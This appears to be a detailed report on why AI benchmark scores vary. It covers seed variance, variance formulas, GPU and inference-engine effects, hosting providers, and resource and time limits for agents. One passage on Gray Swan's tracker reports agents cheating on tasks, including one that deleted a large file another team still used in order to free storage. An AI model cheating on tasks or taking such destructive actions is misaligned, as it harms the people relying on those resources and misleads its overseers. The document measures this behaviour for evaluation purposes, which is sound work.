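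Some widely used mathematics benchmarks are barely larger than the invented evaluation. AMC'23 has 40 competition problems and AIME'24 has 30, so one more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on both benchmarks with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points.

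The top of that range is probably a mistake. If a model's answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score cannot be above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's main results, the standard deviations for these small sets are mostly between 3 and 6 points. A gap of 15 points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring seeds is more plausible. Even 5 points is large compared with the disputed improvements, which are about 10 points.

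Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models with ten seeds and a single setup. The developers of the OpenRS models had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to improve a small DeepSeek model, and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the re-test, the original model scored 28.7% on AIME'24 and the three OpenRS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them a significant improvement. Luck with seeds is one possible reason for the difference between the reported and re-tested results. Another is that the papers under review had used different evaluation programs and temperatures, and had averaged between one and 64 answers per problem.

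Other gains remained when the evaluations were repeated. DeepScaleR, trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and also outperformed that model on the 2025 problems. Models fine-tuned on worked solutions from larger models improved on nearly every benchmark.

The model LIMR scored ten points higher than its base model on AIME'24 but about one point lower on AIME'25. Running AIME'24 with more seeds could not have revealed this difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues see a pattern of overfitting, meaning that training improved performance on familiar problems but not on new ones. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so part of the difference may be due to chance in which problems were chosen.

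All nine models in the seed experiment are old and small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Current models would vary much less on these problems if they solved nearly all of them, because a task with a 98% chance of success seldom has a different result from one run to the next. Results still vary on tasks that a model solves only some of the time, and evaluators usually choose tasks of about that difficulty because they separate models best.

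### Repeated runs of newer models

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models, up to GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They evaluated 12 models and ten reasoning strategies on six sets of problems, repeating every evaluation 30 times. A reasoning strategy is a procedure built around a model, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored the runner-up in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model outscored the second-best in 88%. Comparing the top two strategies with one full run each would therefore fail to show the better one ahead almost a quarter of the time.

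Potatmitis and colleagues then tried to reduce the variation. Neither lowering the temperature to 0 nor increasing reasoning effort made a consistent difference. Clearer prompts and better extraction of answers raised the average scores but did not change their spread. On one number puzzle, some strategies search through partial solutions and use a model to grade each one. Replacing that model with an exact check raised the scores and narrowed their spread.

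They also broke down the variance of individual results by cause. Differences between benchmarks, systems and questions, including which systems suit which questions, accounted for most of it. Only about 1% came from whole runs going better or worse than others. A quarter remained unexplained, and much of that is probably chance on individual questions, since the same system can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A language model graded the answers to one of the six problem sets, so some of the apparent instability may come from the grading.

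### Dividing the variance between tasks and runs

If chance mostly strikes task by task, a simple formula covers both the choice of tasks and chance between runs. For n tasks with m runs each,

variance of the mean score = (between-task variance + within-task variance/m)/n

The between-task variance measures how much the tasks differ in their probability of success. The within-task variance measures the randomness in a single attempt. It is p(1 − p) for a task with success probability p, averaged over the tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the within-task term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

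Suppose that half of all tasks of some kind give model A a 90% chance of success and the other half give it 50%. Its average is 70%, as in the invented example. Every task is 20 points away from that average, so the between-task variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The within-task variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. Taking square roots gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

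| Design | Attempts | For all tasks of this kind | For the chosen tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 tasks, 3 runs each | 60 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 200 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 tasks, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

When the score is used to estimate performance on tasks in general, running the 20 tasks ten times cuts the standard error from about 10 points to about 5, and no number of further runs would take it below 4.5. Using the same 200 attempts on 200 different tasks would cut it to about 3. A common mistake is to put all 200 results from ten runs of 20 tasks into the simple formula for the standard error, which treats them as results from 200 different tasks and gives 3.2 points instead of the correct 5.3.

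In practice, repeated runs may help less than this. The standard deviations in the KTH experiment imply that within-task variance was roughly half of the total in a typical configuration, compared with four fifths in the worked case. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, running 20 such tasks ten times each would lower the standard error only from 10.6 points to about 8.

An author can roughly estimate how the variance splits within and between tasks by running the full evaluation a second time and counting the tasks whose result changes. Half the share of changed results estimates the within-task variance. In the worked case, about seven of the 20 tasks would change. If none did, further runs would waste money.

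New tasks can cost far more than new runs, as they did for PaperBench, where each rubric took weeks. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

m = √((within-task variance/between-task variance) × (cost of a new task/cost of a run))

In the worked example, if writing a task takes as many resources as ten runs, the author should run each task six or seven times. If writing a task takes no more than one run does, two runs per task are enough.

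### When only these 20 tasks matter

Sometimes the results don't need to generalise beyond the 20 tasks. The tasks might be the jobs that the author wants to hand over every week, or a fixed set of checks that a company runs before each release. Then only the within-task variance counts, so the standard error for ten runs falls to 2.9 points. Running 180 other tasks would not make this estimate more precise.

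Even on these same 20 tasks, one full run is a weak basis for ranking A above B. Suppose A solves ten of the tasks 90% of the time and the other ten half the time. A would then score 11 or lower, no better than B's one result, in about 9% of full runs.

If B's scores vary about as much as A's, six full runs of each model would give the author an 80% chance of detecting a true 15-point lead on these 20 tasks. Establishing the same lead on tasks of this kind in general would take about 115 tasks, with each model attempting each task once. The KTH researchers' advice allows for chance differences between runs but treats their 500 tasks as fixed, so it also applies only to a particular set of tasks. For their typical configuration, they calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

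### Scores that hardly change

Averages over many runs are stable, as the formula predicts. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested four DeepSeek models twice, with 64 answers to each question each time. The two averages differed by at most 1.4 points, and usually by less than half a point, even on sets of 30 problems. Averages over 32 answers were generally within about a point of those over 64.

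But the runs have to be independent. Zhu and colleagues also fixed the seed and asked each question up to 16 times. The average often stopped changing after the first few repeats, because the same seed tends to produce the same answers. Scores still varied far more from seed to seed than averages over 64 fresh seeds did. An author who leaves the seed fixed can run an evaluation ten times, get nearly the same score each time, and wrongly conclude that chance doesn't affect the score.

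A stable average can also come with a wide confidence interval. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) scored models on 32 answers per problem and repeated this with three seeds. Their untrained model averaged 32.5%, 33.5% and 34.0% on AIME'24, and the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.2 and 1.2 points for all the models and problem sets they checked. Yet they estimated that their training method improved the score on the 30 AIME'24 problems by 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 19.8. Using 960 answers per model had removed most of the chance variation between runs, and the remaining uncertainty was about how large the gain would be on other problems.

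Scores can be stable even when the tasks change. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that generates logic puzzles in which new facts may overturn an earlier conclusion. They drew 20 fresh sets of puzzles and tested eight models on each. For five of the models, the standard deviation was below 4% of the average score. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance due to lasting differences between models and types of puzzle, was 0.949.

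Several features of this design made stable results more likely. Each set contained 30 conversations of each of two types, with several questions per conversation, and all the puzzles were easy ones from the same generator. Tasks from an author's own work are likely to differ much more from one another. The correlation was also high partly because the models ranged from weak to strong, so it does not show that one set of puzzles could distinguish two models of similar ability.

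### Many runs on few scenarios

Evaluators who study rare or harmful behaviour often repeat a small number of scenarios many times, because realistic scenarios are hard to write. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models tested has a score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

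The scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty-five scenarios are enough to establish a difference that large. Even if each model behaved the same way on every repeat of a scenario, so that repeats added no information, the standard error of the difference would be only about 10 points.

The scenarios matter much more for the smaller gap between Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%. Neon could have got that score by cheating in 8% of its runs in every scenario, or by always cheating in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. In the first case, more runs would make the estimate more precise. In the second, the score depends on how many of the scenarios Gray Swan wrote lead Neon to cheat. Its standard error as an estimate for other scenarios would be about five points, however many times Gray Swan repeated the same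 ones. Results for each scenario would show which case is closer to the truth.

A low score has a similar limit. Astra's 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which it cheated one time in five. The score also doesn't rule out cheating in kinds of situations that the sample missed, just as zero successes in 20 tasks doesn't rule out success on other kinds of tasks. Such gaps are more likely here because scenarios that share an environment are less varied than a random sample.

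## Experiments that change the hardware or inference software

Repeating an evaluation on one workstation can't show whether another machine would give a higher or lower score on average. To find that out, researchers keep the model, tasks and settings the same and change only the hardware or the inference engine.

### How a machine can change an answer

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

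Language models usually run in 16-bit formats that are hardly more precise than this. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a widely used 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

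The order of the additions depends on how a GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic, divides up the work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains this through batches, the groups of requests that an inference engine processes together. In a large batch, each GPU core can calculate whole sums for one request. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel (the program for a single operation on the GPU) splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. Using another type of GPU, or more GPUs, can also change the kernels and how they split the sums.

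Many people, including Yuan and colleagues, think outputs vary because the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the kernels that generate text almost never work like that. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. An engine given exactly the same batch again would therefore return the same answers, but on a shared server the batch depends on who else is using it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) accepts this explanation and adds that a fixed seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not the rounding.

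These tiny rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model's two likeliest next tokens on one hardware configuration were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. On another configuration, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. At temperature 0, the two answers therefore differed from that word onward.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds with those kernels and 26 seconds with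 the standard engine.

### Twelve hardware configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. In BF16, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's score on the 30 problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the configurations. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.0 point, although more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere in their wording. In FP32, the standard deviation fell to 0 on AIME'24 and 0.1 points on MATH500, but FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs.

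Most of the nine-point standard deviation across machines looks like chance variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0.7 and averaged many answers per problem. For the DeepSeek model in BF16, the standard deviation across six configurations was 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on AIME'24 with different seeds, the standard deviation was 6.3 points. Averaging would reduce this chance variation to about 1.6 points with 16 answers and 0.8 with 64, so these results give no sign that any configuration was consistently better.

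In that experiment, changing the hardware had much the same effect as changing the seed. If the hypothetical author moved the 20 tasks to another GPU, a few passes would probably become failures and a few failures would become passes, but the same could happen in a second run on the first GPU. The error from chance variation between runs already includes these changes.

### Five inference engines

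Changing the inference engine can alter more than the rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines for running models locally (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They tested five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit format and GPU the same, used temperature 0, sent one request at a time and averaged the scores over 12 seeds.

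The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest scores among the five engines and the reference:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

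Pape and colleagues emphasise the largest gap, 16.6 points. The median of the 20 gaps is about 3.3 points, and even that is larger than the typical difference between two engines, because each gap is between the best and worst of six scores.

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. At temperature 0, most of the engines returned the same score with all 12 seeds, so each of their averages contains only one independent result. vLLM's scores varied, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points for Qwen3 Thinking 30B on GPQA Diamond. Six single runs with that much variation would typically span about 6.5 points, almost twice the gap between the engines.

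The ranking of the five models also matched the reference in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA Diamond, where the DeepSeek model answered one more question correctly than Qwen3 4B instead of five fewer. Most of the models were far apart in ability, so this agreement in rankings is weak evidence about models as close as A and B.

The totals understate how many individual answers changed. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model gave different answers with Ollama than with the reference on 27% of the questions, including some it got wrong both times.

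### Wrong defaults and numerical drift

Both gaps above ten points come from Ollama, and Pape and colleagues traced much of them to two of its default settings. Ollama adds a beginning-of-text marker to each prompt, even when the user supplies the complete prompt and turns on the option to send it unchanged. Removing the marker raised Llama's score on GSM8K by 8.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.4. Ollama also applies a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. Worked math solutions often need to repeat numbers and symbols, which may be why turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. The researchers tested the two corrections separately, so the gains can't simply be added.

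LMDeploy inserted the same marker for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised the model's GSM8K score from 73.5% to 78.2%. The reference and the other three engines (all except Ollama) had scored between 78.2% and 78.5%. Giving these engines the same prompt therefore removed almost all of the difference between their scores on this benchmark, which has over a thousand questions.

Numerical drift, the accumulated effect of different rounding, changed scores less and in no consistent direction. One source is prefix caching, in which an engine saves time by reusing its calculations for the beginning of a prompt. On GPQA Diamond, turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.5 points (only seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by half a point in llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no single optimisation that reliably helped or harmed performance.

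Averaging over runs reduces the effect of drift, provided that the runs differ. It does not change the effect of a wrong prompt or setting, which someone has to notice and correct.

Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K tests for Llama and the DeepSeek model on NVIDIA's L40 GPU instead of the H100. The gaps between engines grew slightly, to 11.5 and 17.2 points, but each engine's score changed by less than one point. For these models, the choice of software therefore affected scores far more than the choice of GPU. The gaps also remained large at temperature 0.7.

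Readers of a paper often can't tell which inference engine its authors used. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers published at five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to identify 9,018 whose authors had run open models. For 3,860 of these (43%), they found a GitHub repository with a list of the software it needs, though such lists don't always fix the versions. Another 663 papers linked to sites that they did not inspect in this way. Of the 2,257 papers with no link to code, only 36% named the engine.

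### Five computing clusters

Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that hardware measurably affects accuracy after running the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. AIME'24 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model with 1.5 billion parameters and by up to 6 points for the DeepSeek 7B model. Each score was an average over several seeds, ten by default.

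Averages over ten seeds still vary by chance. With a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds, the DeepSeek model's ten-seed average has a standard error of 2.0 points. Even on identical hardware, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4.6 points, and they would differ by 6 points or more about one time in five.

The 8-point difference is less likely to be due to chance. In the re-test of published models, the three OpenRS versions had standard deviations between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Chance alone would produce a span of 8 points or more about 14% of the time with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, and well below 1% of the time with one of 4.6. It would also be surprising if the GPU alone had such a large effect, because changing the GPU moved no score by a full point in the larger GSM8K test. Some other difference between the clusters may have contributed.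 Running 64 seeds on each cluster would reduce the standard error to less than a point and probably settle the question.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, which can differ in their prompts and in how they extract answers. One model scored 26.6% with both, while another scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. With only three seeds per program, that 4.5-point difference is less than two standard errors.

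### Quantised models

People with a single workstation often run a quantised model, in which the weights (the numbers set during training) are stored in fewer bits so that they fit into memory. Quantisation changes the model itself, so averaging more runs will not remove any loss of ability it causes.

The size of the loss is hard to establish by comparing hosted models, because they usually differ in other ways too. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a 9.5-point gap that *Token Arena* attributes to "Turbo" versions in FP8, an eight-bit format. The caption to the same results gives the gap as 12.5 points, so its size is uncertain. AIME 2025 also has few problems, and a standard error of 2.6 points in each score would be enough to produce a 9.5-point gap among 19 versions by chance.

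A model with low-bit weights isn't always a degraded version of the original. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes reference set-ups for several open models, including gpt-oss-120b, whose original release already combines 4-bit and 16-bit weights. The developer Simon Willison, who writes about language models, concludes from differences between hosts that knowing the quantisation is not enough to predict how well a hosted model will perform. Measuring the effect of quantisation would require running the original and quantised versions in the same engine, on enough tasks to detect a loss in performance.

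### Hosting providers

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI describes running several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst. A 40-point difference on 198 questions is too large to be due to chance.

Much of that difference came from faults in the service, such as the empty replies and failed requests. A less obvious fault affected gpt-oss-120B on Amazon Bedrock, accessed through the routing service OpenRouter. The reasoning effort setting did not arrive correctly, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models. An author who tests a model in the week of its release may therefore be measuring bugs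 that the provider will soon fix.

Artificial Analysis now tests for such problems regularly. It runs each model on its own hardware, using the model developer's recommended settings where possible, and reports each provider's accuracy as a percentage of that result. The resulting index combines 500 tool-calling tasks run three times, 250 hard exam questions run ten times, and 25 questions about long documents run 25 times. Its 95% confidence intervals cover only variation between repeats, which is enough here because only performance on these particular tasks matters.

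Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that lower-scoring endpoints generally produced fewer tokens per task. For two models, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many as the reference. This suggests that limits on output or reasoning effort cause many of the worst results, since rounding differences alone are unlikely to halve answer length.

Hosted models can also be inconsistent from one request to the next. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight open models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, at temperature 0. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passed them to 33 providers. Depending on the model, between 26% and 92% of sentences received the same label every time. A sentence counted as inconsistent if even one of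 its 100 labels differed, so these figures don't mean that most individual labels were unreliable. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within providers, so choosing one provider would not have removed it. The labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware.

### How one setup hides its own error

Repeatable results can still be wrong. When Pape and colleagues ran the DeepSeek model on GSM8K in Ollama, it scored 61.87% with each of the 12 seeds, 16.6 points below the reference. An author who used only Ollama could not have detected this gap from those 12 results.

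If setups differ in their lasting effect on a score, that effect adds a further term to the variance:

total standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + s²)

Here s is the standard deviation between setups. The gaps in the engine comparison give some idea of its size. The median gap of 3.3 points among six scores corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where two engines changed the prompt, it was 6.6. With a true success rate of 70% and one run per task, the total standard errors in percentage points are:

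| Standard deviation between setups | 20 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 10.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 6.6 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

With 20 tasks, a standard deviation of 3 points between setups hardly matters, because it raises the standard error only from 10.2 to 10.7. With 500 tasks, it raises the standard error from 2.0 to 3.6. Above about 230 tasks, the setup adds more to the standard error than the choice of tasks and chance between runs combined. An author with 20 tasks would usually gain more from writing more tasks than from buying a second machine. The exception is when the setup is misconfigured, which can lower a score by more than the difference between A and B.

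Comparing two models on one workstation cancels any effect that is the same for both. But Ollama's wrong defaults did not affect all models equally. Qwen3 4B, whose prompts don't use the beginning-of-text marker, scored 90.8% on GSM8K both in Ollama and in the reference. Its lead over the DeepSeek model was 12 points in the reference and 29 in Ollama. If two models expect different prompt formats, testing both in one engine could give either an unfair advantage.

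Evaluations of agents can be affected by further software faults, because the engine has to detect the model's tool calls. Artificial Analysis had to patch the part of SGLang that parses these calls to run Meta's Muse Spark Open. Without such a patch, a coding agent might fail tasks it could otherwise solve. The engine comparison did not include agents, so its median gap may understate the difference between engines in the invented evaluation.

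### What a second machine or engine adds

The blogger ndurner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security evaluations sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two systems. One ran Transformers on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, and the other ran vLLM on an H100. Since both the GPU and the engine changed, the comparison can't identify the cause. To separate their effects, the blogger would have to run the same engine on both GPUs, or both engines on the same GPU.

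Rerunning the 20 tasks in a second engine is a poor way to detect even a serious fault. In the earlier example where A has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and 50% on the rest, the difference between two full runs has a standard error of 13 points. A loss of 16.6 points would be only about three tasks, and about seven would change their result between runs even without a fault.

A better check is to run the same model on a large public benchmark with a published score and settings. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the standard error is little more than a point, so a loss of 16.6 points would be obvious. Epoch AI describes trying to reproduce known scores before trusting a provider.

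The author can also send a few prompts to both engines and compare the exact tokens that reach the model, the active settings and the length of the answers. This may reveal a fault that the scores on 20 tasks would not. On GPQA Diamond, the DeepSeek model's answers were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in the reference, and a handful of questions would probably be enough to show that difference.

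If the author plans to run each task twice anyway, doing one run in each engine halves the variance that the choice of setup adds to the average score, with almost no extra effort. With a standard deviation of 3 points between setups, this lowers the total standard error for 20 tasks only from 8.5 to 8.2 points. For 500 similar tasks, it would fall from 3.4 to 2.6. Two engines are too few to estimate how much setups vary in general, and if their scores differ, the author can't tell from the difference alone which is closer to the model's real ability.

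Other people can do some of this checking if they know what the author ran. Pape and colleagues ask for the engine and its version, the exact model file and precision, the hardware, the generation settings, how the prompt was handled, and a result for each task. For a hosted model, they ask for the provider, the date and all settings sent with the request. Artificial Analysis publishes most of these details for its reference runs, including the launch options, so that a provider with a low score can look for the setting that differs.

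## Experiments that change an agent's working environment

A coding agent needs a working environment as well as an inference engine. For each task, the harness usually starts a container, an isolated system with its own files and a fixed share of the machine's memory and processors. The agent installs packages, compiles code and runs tests there. Any of these steps can fail because the container runs out of memory, a download stalls or the time limit expires.

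Some failures happen before the agent runs any commands. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts these as errors, separately from failed attempts. Some of its containers took too long to start, so no agent could access them. In others, the package installer failed, so most harnesses could not set up the agent's tools. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure problems also limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini.

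### Six memory and processor settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, examines why the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in Anthropic's computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The paper traces the mismatch to differences in how the two systems enforced resource limits.

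A container has two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system kills it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended one figure per task, and Anthropic's cluster used that figure for both settings. If the figure was 4 GB, a momentary rise in memory use to 4.1 GB ended the run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforcing the recommended amounts (1x) to setting no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

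| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | none detectable (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Up to 3x, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. This hardly affected the score because, according to Anthropic, most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. The experiment may still have missed a small gain. If half of the runs that no longer crashed had passed, the score would have risen by less than two points, and scores at the moderate settings varied by about that much.

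Between 3x and no cap, the score rose by almost 4 points, while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a pass, that would account for less than half of the gain. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that agents could now use solutions that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large libraries or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

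One of the tasks requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models first install the usual Python data-science libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container crashes during the installation, before the agent has written any solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which model looks better on this task.

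Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, it ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If results varied between runs as much as in the KTH experiment, that difference would have a standard error of about one point. Chance could explain much of the difference, although the score rose with every increase in memory.

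Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. In a 20-task evaluation, each task is worth 5 points, so a 3-point gap can't occur. A more realistic worry at that size is a machine with much less memory than the tasks need, which could make the agent fail several of them.

The Terminal-Bench team has since changed how it sets resource limits. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported at the release of version 2.1 that, in eight tasks, at least one valid solution could not finish consistently with the resources provided. For version 4.0, the team followed Anthropic's method of first running the tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. It gave every task eight hours, and it now treats any change in an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the evaluation.

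### Time limits

Time limits can matter more than memory. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Even on the repaired version, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. At the standard limits, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a simple harness that comes with the benchmark. Allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The models had looked less capable in Terminus-2 mostly because it was slower and they ran out of time.

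Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and summarise the gain as 5 to 10 points. Gains for the 13 models they tested both ways varied more widely, from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, and six models gained less than 5 points. GPT-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Flash with the limits (62.7% to 63.6%) but well above it without them (74.6% to 66.3%). Chance has probably exaggerated this change, because the pair is one of the most striking, but the example shows how identical limits can still favour one model over another.

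In Gupta and colleagues' logs, slow replies and repeated requests to the model used up part of the agents' time limit. Running several tasks at once on one machine also divided its network bandwidth, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. Running four tasks in parallel to finish sooner may therefore produce a lower score than running them one after another. Anthropic has seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because its models reply more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this effect.

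### How much the harness matters

Epoch AI considers the harness the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark, especially for weaker models. It rates the effect of the rest of the environment as moderate unless something is broken. However, the double-digit differences it reports on SWE-bench Verified are maximums, and typical differences are smaller.

On a small evaluation, chance can look like a harness effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%, a loss of four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness, with nothing changed, moved its score from 73% to 87%, a gain of two tasks. One harness came last with all three models, which would happen about one time in 16 if the harnesses were equally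 good.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of swapping harnesses with the effect of rerunning the same one unchanged. They tested seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the median comparison, swapping the harness changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was consistently ahead. On 445 other tasks from the benchmark, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from 0.9 points in mini-SWE-agent's favour to 1.2 in Claude Code's.

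Two combinations of model and harness stood out, which suggests that a harness that suits one model may lower another's score. On the larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. The likely cause is a cap on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. The cap ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

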